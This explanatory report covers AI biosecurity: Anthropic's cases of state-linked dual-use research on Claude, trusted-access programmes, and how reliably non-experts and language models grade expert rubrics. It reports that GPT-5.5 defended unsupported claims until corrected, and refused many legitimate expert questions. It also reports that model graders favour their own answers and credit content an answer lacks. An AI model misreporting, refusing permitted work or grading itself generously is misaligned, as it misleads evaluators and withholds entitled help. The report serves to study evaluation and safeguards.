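Anthropic explicitly estimates uplift for only one of the five projects, the one on bird flu. It says that Claude's help across the dual-use cases ranged from organising documents to real research assistance and acceleration.

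The same report is more systematic about other kinds of misuse. For cyberattacks, Anthropic considers how much AI changed an attacker's speed, scale and depth. For some conventional weapons projects, it uses a standard engineering scale to rate the maturity of what the users were building. The biology cases have no equivalent measure, so they are hard to compare with one another.

The bird flu estimate is based on a detailed reading of the exchanges. Anthropic adds that it fits what the company knows about the two models involved, neither of which can do expert-level biology. Together, these are reasonable evidence that the help was modest. The label "clerical" is less convincing, because Anthropic applies it to data analysis and to thinking up and designing studies, which many scientists would consider the core of their job. There is also no comparison group, as in any live case.

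The grant application written in an hour is even harder to judge. An established laboratory could presumably have written it without help, given more time. Saved time counts as uplift only if it makes the project more likely to succeed. It might have done so for a funded team with a deadline, but the investigators could hardly have learned from the conversation whether time was short.

### Reading intent from circumstances

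Anthropic describes the five researchers as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way". The company told the newspaper that, because it was uncertain of the researchers' intent, it had erred on the side of caution.

Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, since a capable one would present the work as beneficial. Even an honest answer from a researcher might not reveal a project's purpose, because the researcher may not know it. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

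This is a good reason to look beyond the text, but it can also make suspicion impossible to dispel. If a therapeutic aim may be a disguise and sincere scientists may serve a hidden purpose, neither a sensible proposal nor an honest researcher can clear a project. Investigators need to know what evidence would count in the user's favour.

On the day the report came out, Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, listed what he would examine: the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active biological weapons programme. His comments appear in *Anthropic report*, a newsletter article by the physician Céline Gounder (2026). Without that context, he thinks it would be a leap to treat the five cases as signs of a secret programme. The pathogens in the report occur naturally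 and threaten public health today, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Research at a military institute is not suspicious in itself either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops.

Koblentz takes the same view of users who hid their identity or location. Secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but scientists may also hide these details just to get the best tools for their research and careers. A second expert, whom Gounder does not name, says the cases are consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as their American and European counterparts.

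A little arithmetic shows why a sign that is common among innocent people adds so little:

odds of harm after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of harmful users who show it ÷ share of harmless users who show it)

Suppose 1,000 people ask an online forum how to open a watch, and two of them have stolen theirs. If 80% of thieves and 20% of honest owners hide their names, thieves are four times as likely to do so, and a hidden name raises the chance of theft from 0.2% to about 0.8%. If half of the thieves but only one in a thousand honest owners have a watch with the serial number filed off, thieves are 500 times as likely to have one, and this sign alone raises the chance of theft to about 50%.

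Most of the signs in the five projects look more like hidden names than filed-off serial numbers. The vague progress reports in the toxin project may be the closest to an exception, though a scientist might also be vague because of a rival, a patent or a secrecy rule that covers harmless work too. Investigators also have to avoid counting one fact several times. Where the state runs most large laboratories, state funding, a state institute and a national research programme may together be only one piece of evidence.

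The starting odds that a project is weapons work matter as much as the signs, and they depend largely on whether the country has a weapons programme. Governments usually know more about that than an AI company does. Anthropic used some evidence of this kind in the venom case, where international compliance assessments had raised concerns about the country's interest in that class of toxins. But the company also sees drafts, plans and progress reports that governments may never see. It shared its findings on the first project with authorities and other AI companies.

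Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases without having to settle any of this, because the users were in places where it does not offer its services. A rule about location is much easier to apply than a judgment about purpose, but a ban based on location is not a judgment about the biology. If the same researchers had been in a country that Anthropic serves, the company would have had to decide whether the science itself justified a ban.

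### The 30-day review

Five hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate how common such projects are. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder points out that the company did not identify the projects or say how many had that potential.

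The missing number matters because two worrying projects out of 35 would suggest a very different situation from fifteen. Even a precise count would not describe biologists in general, since the review began with institutions that already concerned the company. The review still gives some support to Koblentz, because most of the work even within this group was ordinary. Anthropic takes the cases to show that state-linked researchers are using its models for significant dual-use work, often knowing that it is dual-use. It does not read them as evidence that Claude is bringing biological attacks closer.

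Anthropic concludes, particularly from the toxin projects, that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, because nobody can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use research. The evidence supports this for human investigators too, who could not establish intent even with weeks of messages and institutional records. They could, however, notice a pattern across many exchanges and, in the bird flu case, estimate how much help the user had already received.

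Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the projects and reporting them publicly. But he called it bad news that the effort was voluntary, and worse news that no US government policy requires companies to evaluate their models for biological risks to national security. Gounder added that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish the report. Another company could therefore receive the same requests and never investigate them.

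Investigators also need records, but some business customers have contracts that prevent an AI company from keeping any of their conversations, which leaves little to examine after a flag. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, but Anthropic's safeguards can still detect misuse. The company developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so Anthropic temporarily put their privacy ahead of its ability to investigate them.

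### Judging the person instead of the answer

Anthropic's own remedy is trusted access, in which a company checks a user or an organisation once, in advance, and then gives approved users answers that it refuses to others. Export licensing officers similarly check a buyer's stated end use.

OpenAI has several programmes of this kind for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application for its mainline models, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains how to obtain a specialised family of models. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers certain institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services, and *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* is for people who build defences against biological threats. At Anthropic, life scientists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to the company's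 *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes a model it does not offer to the general public.

| Programme | What it opens | Who can get in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline models for biology work | Vetted organisations |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind Discovery | A specialised model for everyday research | Organisations that pass a review |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind Research | Specialised models for frontier biology, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass an additional review; only a limited set get the GPT-6 model |
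| OpenAI, Special Access Program | A less restricted version of its services | Select institutions with service agreements |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Advanced models for biodefence | Vetted developers and government partners |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted life scientists |

In late August 2026, Anthropic said it was setting up an access programme for life science professionals in partnership with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Other researchers in biology and chemistry had to stay with its Opus models. Soon afterwards, R&D World described the programme as invitation-only and open to selected US organisations, but researchers can now apply.

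The US government has also had a say in who counts as trusted. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported in June that more than 100 companies and institutions would get Mythos 5 after the government allowed its release to them, though that list covered much more than biology.

Applicants for access to OpenAI's mainline models must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, the authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion. For GPT-Rosalind, the first principle in OpenAI's *Request access* is beneficial use, meaning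 that the organisation does legitimate scientific research.

Nearly all of these criteria describe an institution. With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI approves the organisation, whose administrators then give access to particular employees. Approval for one laboratory does not cover the whole university, and a university email address is not enough to get access. The employer therefore does most of the checking on individual scientists, and the quality of that checking depends on how well the employer is managed.

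OpenAI monitors GPT-Rosalind's everyday Discovery tier more strictly than its Research tier, although Research supports more advanced biology. Organisations that have passed the additional review therefore get stronger models and less scrutiny of how they use them. That makes sense if the review is good at detecting danger, but it also makes a mistaken approval more harmful.

Companies can also judge a project before it starts. Anthropic offers scientists up to $50,000 in free credits per project and puts applications through a biosecurity assessment to check that the work would not speed up something harmful. Assessors see a stated plan instead of scattered questions, which should make their task easier, but the plan is the applicant's own account of the work.

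Trusted access leaves many people out. OpenAI's academic route to GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at US universities, and the institutional route requires a business agreement. An independent researcher has no institution to vouch for the work, and a small laboratory may have nobody to put in charge of insider risk. Trusted access also excludes companies that want to build GPT-Rosalind into products for their own customers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that unverified users still cannot use Fable 5 for virology or toxicology. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause considerable friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

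A virologist in a country that neither company serves has no legitimate way to get access. If Gounder's unnamed expert is right, some of the people in Anthropic's five cases were in this position. Working there would have disqualified them from trusted access too, and Anthropic would still not know what their research was for.

Verification is better for holding users accountable than for judging their intentions. Checking a passport and a university post confirms who someone is, but a scientist with bad intentions can have both. Approved users are also often the people a good answer would help most, because an expert may be missing only one detail. OpenAI's insider-risk conditions address the danger of an approved user who intends harm, but they depend on a colleague noticing a problem and reporting it.

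## Whether rubrics let non-experts and language models grade like experts

Testing a model before release can produce thousands of answers, and few people can tell a sound answer in biology or chemistry from one that only looks sound. These experts can do much of their work once by writing a rubric, which a generalist reviewer (a person without training in the science) or a language model then applies to every answer. The choice of grader and the kind of rubric both affect how closely the resulting grades match the experts' own.

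### Turning a judgment into instructions

An expert writing a rubric has to split a verdict into parts that someone else can check. The expert typically works out one or more good answers, breaks them into separate statements and decides how many points each statement is worth. Testing the draft rubric on real answers then shows which items graders interpret differently.

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes OpenAI's benchmark of 750 research tasks in biology and medicinal chemistry, for which 173 scientists wrote 19,020 scoring criteria. Each criterion covers a single claim, calculation or decision, and a grader must be able to mark it as met or unmet from the answer alone. The scientists also had to avoid rewarding the same thing twice and to base every criterion on evidence or expert consensus.

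Rules like these require more work from the rubric's author and less from the grader. Only a baker can judge whether an answer explains fermentation well, but anyone who can read can check whether it tells the cook to wait until the dough has doubled in size. The second criterion is narrower, though, so a grader who knew nothing about bread could award the point even if the rest of the answer were nonsense.

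First drafts of rubrics are often too strict or too loose. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a rubric that rejects alternative units can lower the score of a model that knows the answer. They cite a RAND study of language models, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whose criteria were too rigid at first and were later corrected. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink of the UK government's AI Security Institute needed several rounds of revision before a language-model grader's scores closely followed the experts' scores. Little of that effort carried over to the next task, which had a different procedure and needed a new list of criteria.

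### Three ways to score a bread recipe

Suppose someone asks an AI model how to bake a plain yeast loaf, and a baker writes a rubric with ten items: flour, water, yeast, salt, mixing, kneading, letting the dough rise, shaping, oven temperature and baking time. Answer A covers nine of them in detail but leaves out letting the dough rise, so the loaf comes out too dense to eat. Answer B leaves out the salt and the shaping, and its loaf is bland and lopsided but edible.

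| Form of rubric | Answer A (no rising) | Answer B (no salt or shaping) | What the grader must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, one point per item | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Whether each item is there |
| Overall scale, 1 to 5 | 1 from a baker, perhaps 4 from a non-baker | 4 from a baker, perhaps 3 from a non-baker | How bread works |
| Checklist with critical items | Fail | Pass, with 8 of 10 | Whether each item is there |

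The checklist is easy to apply but ranks the two answers in the wrong order. With an overall scale, where the grader gives the whole answer one score, a baker can put the brick at the bottom, but a non-baker gets almost no help. The third form marks some items as critical, so that an answer without them fails whatever else it contains. This gives non-bakers the baker's most important piece of knowledge.

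A checklist gives credit for each correct step, even though a procedure fails if any essential step is missing or wrong. If a recipe had ten essential steps and an answer had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, its average checklist score would be 90%, but its chance of getting all ten right would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

Giving important items more points only partly prevents answers from passing without them. With a pass mark of 70%, an answer that omits an item is certain to fail only if that item is worth more than 30% of the points. A rubric can have at most three such items, and many laboratory procedures surely have more than three steps where an error can ruin the result.

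LifeSciBench uses weighted points and a 70% pass mark, so Answer A would pass under its rule if the items had equal weight. Even under that fairly forgiving rule, GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, earned at least half the points on 109 tasks but passed them less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that such answers are plausible but miss a required constraint, use the wrong evidence or leave a calculation unfinished.

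Pencharz and colleagues built critical items into a scale from 0 to 10. To earn a given score, an answer must meet the requirements for that score and every lower one, and the grader stops at the first failure. Any answer that scores below 5 lacks something essential. They tried the scale on a harmless task, writing instructions for genetically modifying a petunia to tolerate a pesticide without spreading the change through its pollen.

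They also kept a separate checklist with partial credit. Two answers may both score only 2 because of the same omission, although one would otherwise have scored 3 and the other 8. The difference matters for uplift because a user who gets the second answer may need only one follow-up question to get a working plan. Pass-or-fail grading of a single answer would count both as equally harmless.

### RAND's comparison of assistants and models

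Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested whether language models and people without biology training could apply an expert rubric. The biology material came from the 2025 RAND study by Persaud and colleagues and consisted of 48 questions, each with one answer and its own list of 1 to 22 one-point items. RAND has not published the questions because they are dual-use.

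Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, wrote the answers. Three biologists with doctorates graded them, and Dev and colleagues treated the mean of the three scores as the truth. Three research assistants then graded all 48 answers with the same rubric. They had university degrees but at most introductory college biology, and received no training for the task. Five language models also graded the answers.

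The researchers measured how far each grader was from the experts:

normalised mean error = average of (distance between the grader's score and the experts' mean ÷ length of the scale)

An error of 0.10 on a ten-item list means the grader was off by an average of one point, in either direction. The assistants' error was 0.187, and GPT-4.1's was 0.120 when it received the whole rubric in a single prompt.

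| Grader | Whole rubric at once | One item at a time | Rubric rewritten by a model | Prompt tuned by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Research assistants | 0.187 | – | – | – |

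With the plain rubric, four of the five models came closer to the experts than the assistants did, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did clearly worse. The models and assistants differed much more in cost than in accuracy. Each assistant took about four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 finished in 16 seconds for about 16 cents. Neither cost includes the biologists' time, which was needed to measure the error.

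GPT-4.1's advantage over the assistants is less certain than the table suggests. Dev and colleagues compared three sets of GPT-4.1 scores with the three assistants' scores and found a statistically significant gap of 5.3 percentage points. When they controlled for individual graders, the gap fell to 1.5 points with a standard error of 2.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

The 144 human scores came from only three assistants, each with their own grading habits. The estimated human error was 0.187 before the controls, which is the average for all three assistants, and 0.137 after. It probably fell because the second calculation compares GPT-4.1 with one particular assistant, who was much closer to the experts than the other two. If so, the other two had an average error of about 0.21, and one person with a rubric graded nearly as well as the model.

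The smaller gap also does not show that GPT-4.1 and the assistants are equally good. The researchers calculated that their sample was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Their statement that the model "achieves equivalent accuracy" in biology is therefore too strong, although they describe the human comparison as a small, preliminary pilot.

The report is also inconsistent about what help the assistants could use. One chapter mentions instructions that discouraged web searches, but an appendix says nobody encouraged or discouraged using the internet or AI tools. If an assistant consulted a chatbot, the study was partly comparing one model with another.

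The same report has firmer results for school essays. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each after a short training exercise. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs, and the gap remained significant after the controls. The model did better even though most readers can form some opinion of an essay without specialist knowledge.

RAND did not train its graders, so its results may underestimate what generalist reviewers can achieve. Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024) found in *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* that undergraduates could reach and keep substantial agreement with an instructor, especially when they had proper training and a good rubric. Those students were grading a subject taught at their own level, which is easier than specialist biology, but a company that relies on generalist reviewers could also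 train them.

### Why more elaborate instructions did worse

Dev and colleagues expected that more structure might improve the models' grading. In one method, a language model rewrote the rubric to add a role for the grader to play, finer rules and more examples. In another, software searched for a version of the prompt that performed better. For essays and for a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the researchers also had a model break each rubric into a tree of smaller, separately weighted criteria.

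Most of these changes made the grading worse or left it about the same. The grading worsened most on the harmful-request test, where GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 with the plain rubric to 0.235 with the tree of criteria, 0.436 with the rewritten rubric and 0.469 with the tuned prompt. Under the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had errors of 0.436 or 0.437, which suggests that the new instructions pushed those four towards the same default score.

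The researchers offer two explanations. Extra detail may add noise, because a grader has more text to misread and more rules that do not quite fit the case. The prompts may also have been tuned to the wrong data. Expert-graded answers are scarce, so the researchers had one model write answers aimed at particular scores and kept only those to which a second model gave the intended score. This removed the answers on which the two models disagreed, which are probably the most useful for improving a grader.

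A simpler reason may also have contributed. The experts had scored with the original rubric, so any rule added later moved the model away from the instructions they had followed. Even a sensible rule could therefore increase the measured error against their scores.

Grading one item at a time was the exception. In biology, it reduced the error for all three of the weaker models, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse with it, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers think that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once and that larger ones do not.

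*Simpler Is Better* shows that machine-written detail seldom helped when added to a rubric written by experts. Biologists wrote the plain biology rubric, which already listed as many as 22 specific items for a single answer. The study gives no reason to replace such a list with a vague overall scale, though its title could mislead rubric writers into thinking it does.

Removing instructions can harm grading just as much. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a study of school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence, GPT-4o reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.73 to 0.75 when it had a rubric and graded examples. With no context in the prompts and no human oversight, kappa fell to −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The researchers removed both together, so the result does not show which mattered more.

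### What the biology scores leave out

These figures don't show whether GPT-4.1 grades like an expert, because that depends on how much the biologists differed from one another. An error of 0.120 would be excellent if each biologist typically differed from the other two by that much, but poor if they differed by 0.02. In the published summary of their 2025 study, Persaud and colleagues report that a language-model grader reached "parity" with human experts in preliminary tests, but they don't report how closely the experts agreed with one another. They say that firm conclusions would need a more rigorous study, and they mention unresolved problems with clarity and with how a rubric should treat the order of steps.

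Averaging the experts' scores can also hide a correct minority opinion. Suppose three bakers score Answer A on an overall scale from 0 to 10. Two skim it and give it 9, while the third notices that the dough never rises and gives it 3. The mean is 7. Measured from that mean as a fraction of the scale, a grader who gives 9 has an error of 0.2 and one who gives 3 has an error of 0.4, although the second grader is right. McCaslin and colleagues similarly argue that majority votes can suppress legitimate dissent.

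A total score can also hide mistakes on individual items. A grader might credit Answer A with a rising step it doesn't include and miss the salt it does include. The total would still be 9, the same as the baker's, so on a checklist the measured error is zero. On a rubric with critical items, the first mistake turns a failure into a pass. RAND's figures measure the distance between scores, so they do not show how often a model would be wrong about an item that decides the verdict.

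A grader's accuracy on Mistral-7B's answers is also weak evidence of its accuracy on current models' answers to difficult tasks. Mistral-7B was much weaker than the models whose danger companies now have to judge. A weak model's mistakes are often easy to spot, while a strong model can write several fluent pages with one serious error. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about current models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks.

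Above all, the biology rubric scores whether an answer is correct and complete, and does not measure uplift. The baker could add an item such as "includes something a beginner would not find with a quick search", but to apply it, the grader would have to know what beginners can find and which parts they would miss. The rubric was meant to let people grade without that kind of expertise.

### Correct answers the authors did not foresee

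Soda bread needs no yeast or rising time because baking soda reacts with an acidic ingredient, such as buttermilk, and fills the dough with gas in the oven. If a model answered a general request for a loaf with a good soda bread recipe, the baker's checklist would deduct points for the missing yeast, kneading and rise, and the version with critical items would fail the answer. A baker would see that the recipe works, but a non-baker following the rubric would have no reason to question the grade.

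Pencharz and colleagues describe this problem in their own tests. Their tasks had many published solutions, and an expert would choose among them based on experience, cost and equipment. When an answer used a valid method missing from the rubric, the language-model grader wrongly gave it a low score. Their only remedy was to have experts list every possible approach in advance, which took a long time.

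A rubric's author can instead describe what a step has to achieve. "Includes a way to fill the dough with gas" covers yeast, sourdough and baking soda, and perhaps methods the author has never tried. But the grader must know whether a proposed method would produce gas. The more methods a criterion allows, the more expertise the grader needs, so experts cannot write a rubric that accepts unfamiliar methods and that anyone can apply reliably.

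In tests for dangerous help, this kind of mistake makes a model look safer than it is. A low score suggests that the model gave little useful help, when it may have found a route that the experts had not considered. The problem probably grows as models improve, because a stronger model is more likely to depart from the standard method and still be right. One partial defence is to let graders mark an answer as "not covered by this rubric" and send it to an expert. Non-experts would use that option imperfectly, but it would bring some of these answers to an expert's attention, which a low score would not.

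### Biases of language-model graders

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems that other researchers have found in language-model graders. These graders tend to favour answers written by the same model, and sometimes favour machine-written text over human text in general. They often prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Style, structure and particular keywords can also affect their scores. When comparing answers in pairs, they may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which makes a consistent ranking impossible.

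A grader biased toward keywords could easily misgrade a critical item. Answer A might say that the loaf "will rise beautifully in the oven", and a careless grader could take this for the missing step. Pencharz and colleagues saw a related failure when their grader occasionally credited information that was not in the answer. It also could not check facts, so its only protection against a confident false statement was the rubric.

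The usual test of a grader is to have experts score some of the same answers and then calculate a correlation or an agreement score. A correlation can miss a serious fault such as consistently generous scoring. If a model gives every recipe two points more than an expert baker does, the correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 5 the model will pass recipes that the baker scored at 3.

Dubois and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, propose a statistical model that separates such effects. In simplified form:

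tendency to score high = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × source of the answer + β₃ × (grader × source)

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ measures how generous the grader is in general, and β₂ measures how good the answers from a given source are. β₃ measures whether this grader treats that source differently than other graders do. The full method places the tendency on a continuous scale, estimates the cut-off points that turn it into marks from 1 to 10, and gives a range of uncertainty for each effect.

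The idea works with simple averages too. Suppose bakers and Model A both grade recipes written by Model A and Model B:

| Recipes written by | Bakers' average | Model A's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Model B | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

Model A scores its rival's recipes half a point too high and its own 1.5 points too high, so its bias toward its own recipes is one point. Without the bakers' scores, someone looking at the scores Model A gave would conclude that its recipes were better. Bias toward longer recipes also has to be checked against the bakers' scores, because a longer recipe may deserve a higher score if it contains more of the necessary steps. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so their results show how to find a bias but not how large biases are in practice.

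Evaluators can reduce some of these problems in advance. Pencharz and colleagues could draw their graders from different model families to avoid favouritism, and they ran the grader ten times on each answer and took the median. Repetition reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent errors, such as always mistaking a keyword for a step.

They also had two experts regrade five answers per task, chosen at random from those the model had judged good enough to work. In the petunia task, the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the sampled answers, mainly because they strictly enforced a requirement to name the exact piece of carrier DNA used to insert the new gene, while the model often accepted answers that didn't meet it.

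That result may mean that the model was too lenient or that the rubric was too strict. The experts had followed the rubric closely rather than using their own discretion, and Pencharz and colleagues were themselves unsure whether naming the carrier made success more likely. A disagreement like this shows which rubric item to rewrite, but only experts can decide how.

Checking only the answers that passed can show that a model graded too generously, but it can't find answers the model wrongly failed. Five answers is also a small sample. Even if the experts had agreed with all five passes, the true share of mistaken passes could have been as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. To bring that limit below 5%, experts would have to check 59 passing answers and find no mistakes.

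Experts may also miss a language model's worst grading mistakes if they check only the answers that seem hard to grade. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) analysed 890 results from studies in which language models scored short answers, mostly written by schoolchildren. How difficult human experts found a scoring task had no measurable effect on how well the models did, and some of the tasks that people found easiest were among the hardest for the models.

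### Newer models and chemistry

There is little public evidence on how well current models grade answers about hazardous biology. The best recent figures come from related fields. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compared a language-model grader with three experts on 108 answers about cancer patients. Across 6,075 pairs of ratings, the model gave exactly the same rating as an expert 80.1% of the time on average. This figure includes agreement by chance. The researchers also selected the 12 cases deliberately, so the rate for ordinary cases could be different.

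*HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy and online security, suggests that the remaining disagreements are likely to be over subjective criteria. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the researchers' on factual criteria and 0.78 on the more subjective criteria about how an answer delivered its advice. The 0.78 came after the researchers had repeatedly reworded the delivery criteria to bring the two sets of scores closer together. Whether an answer would really help a particular person seems closer to the subjective criteria than to the factual ones.

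*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade answers to benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same request. Hazardous substances and biological agents were one of seven subject areas. The model scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harm from 0 to 3 on separate scales, which keeps an answer from being rated harmful merely because it is useful. The model rated many high-level answers as unsafe even though they contained no procedure.

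That finding could mean that general explanations reveal more than people assume, or that the grader was reacting to the subject, as an untrained human reviewer might. Four people validated the benchmark's prompts, but agreement on what a request means does not establish how much harm an answer could do. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 20 models tested, so it graded its own answers and may have favoured them.

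LifeSciBench comes closest to testing model graders on expert science with recent systems, and chemistry is one of its seven subject areas. Liu and colleagues say that independent experts scored a sample of answers with the same rubrics as the automated grader. They list measures such as the average error and how often the two agreed on a pass, but report no results. The tasks concern legitimate research such as drug discovery, so even good results would not show how well the grader handles questions about weapons.

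There is very little public evidence about rubric grading for hazardous chemistry. The RAND studies cover biology, and the chemistry benchmark onepot-Bench 0 measured refusals against official lists. Good results in biology may not transfer to chemistry, because a chemical answer can depend on an exact structure or quantity, and a grader may miss a small error in either. In LifeSciBench, exact outputs such as genetic sequences and chemical structures were among the hardest for models to produce. A model that has trouble writing a correct structure may also have trouble recognising a wrong one, unless the rubric includes the correct structure.

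Dev and colleagues recommend using language models to replace or supplement non-expert graders in large evaluations. They also urge benchmark builders to check the grader against domain experts before relying on it. Their data support using a model to sort many answers cheaply, but give much less support for relying on one alone to judge whether a particular answer contains the one step that matters.

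## What domain experts contribute and why they are scarce

Domain experts write rubrics and supply the scores used to check how well a grader performs. They also question models freely before release and advise companies on cases the written rules do not settle.

### What the experts do

A good test question is one a model cannot answer from memory, and working scientists can draw such questions from their own unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test in which a model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. Academics supplied the experiments and had not yet made the results public.

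Open-ended questioning depends even more on who is asking. In April 2026, three scientists from SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation that also tests AI models, questioned pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Given a research aim and a set of samples, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. Only someone who knew that study could have noticed the match. The model also sometimes made claims that the papers it cited did not support, and it defended them until the questioner pointed out the error. Graders using a rubric written in advance would probably have missed both the match and the unsupported claims.

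Grading long answers takes the most time. Amazon had at least four experts score every plan in its study of 527 non-experts. If each participant wrote one plan and each grading took half an hour, the experts did more than 2,100 gradings over more than 1,000 hours. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial for Beam, a model that anyone can download. Two outside specialists helped a contractor, Nemesys Insights, write the rubric, and one expert then graded all the plans.

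Expert advice can also be a simple list. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that their organisation gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics, which the companies used to filter their models' training data.

| Task | Experts | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing OpenAI's LifeSciBench | 173 | 750 tasks and 19,020 scoring criteria |
| Writing the BioTIER refusal benchmark | 15 | 542 prompts |
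| Supplying results for Bio-Probe | 7 | 21 unpublished results |
| Questioning GPT-5.5 | 3 | About 22 hours of conversation |
| Writing Reflection AI's rubric | 2, plus the contractor's staff | 14 items |
| Grading Reflection AI's trial | 1 | 20 plans |

The largest group in this table wrote questions about legitimate research, while the work closest to judging danger involved one to three people. Hourly pay probably does not explain the difference. RAND's untrained assistants cost $60 an hour, and even at five times that rate, 22 hours of questioning would cost $6,600, a trivial sum for an AI company.

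### Who employs them

AI companies have some experts on staff and hire others through contractors. Deloitte and Signature Science have helped build virology tasks for Anthropic, and Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out. OpenAI also says it works with government bodies and national laboratories on biology.

Governments compete for the same people. The UK AI Security Institute employs the researchers who wrote the petunia rubric. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has hired SecureBio to develop biological tests, and in February 2026 SecureBio announced a similar three-year contract with the European Commission (SecureBio, 2026). Nemesys Insights, which has written a rubric for an AI company, belongs to the consortium that won the Commission's contract, so it will also help a regulator assess such companies.

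The supply of experts can grow. SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025, but it was recruiting engineers and policy specialists as well as virologists.

### Why hiring more is hard

A doctorate in biology covers only a small part of the field. SecureBio's three questioners had 36 years of combined laboratory experience in areas including viruses of the nervous system, gut microbes and bacterial evolution. This experience would not qualify them to judge an answer about chemistry. On World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of rare knowledge, biologists with doctorates scored below 14% on average, and one specialist answered only two questions from their own field.

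Hiring one specialist for each part of a problem is not enough, because someone also has to judge whether the parts work together. A clockmaker, a bell-hanger and a stonemason could each approve their part of a plan to restore a church clock, and the project could still fail because the new bell was too heavy for the old tower. The same applies to assessing a dangerous plan that spans several specialties.

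Weapons experience is rarer still. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, so anyone who joined it straight from university is now in their late seventies or older. Most people with relevant experience today come from biodefence or ordinary pathogen research. A vaccine researcher may know how to grow a virus but not what usually stops a violent group from carrying out a plan. Amazon's study therefore needed experts on such groups as well as technical experts.

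Some of the knowledge is also classified. Anthropic says governments know things about the plans and intentions of potential attackers that it does not. An expert with a security clearance may be able to give a verdict but not the reasons for it, which makes the verdict hard to check or apply to the next case. Anthropic's government partners on the nuclear classifier also had to work around this problem.

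Even a qualified expert may be unable to do the job. GPT-5.5 refused so many questions in the fields of two of SecureBio's three experts that they had trouble assessing its knowledge. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a version without safeguards, but a company will give that version to very few people. Other experts can't fit the testing into their schedules. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week, and a professor with classes to teach and a laboratory to run can't easily clear a week at short notice.

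### Few second opinions

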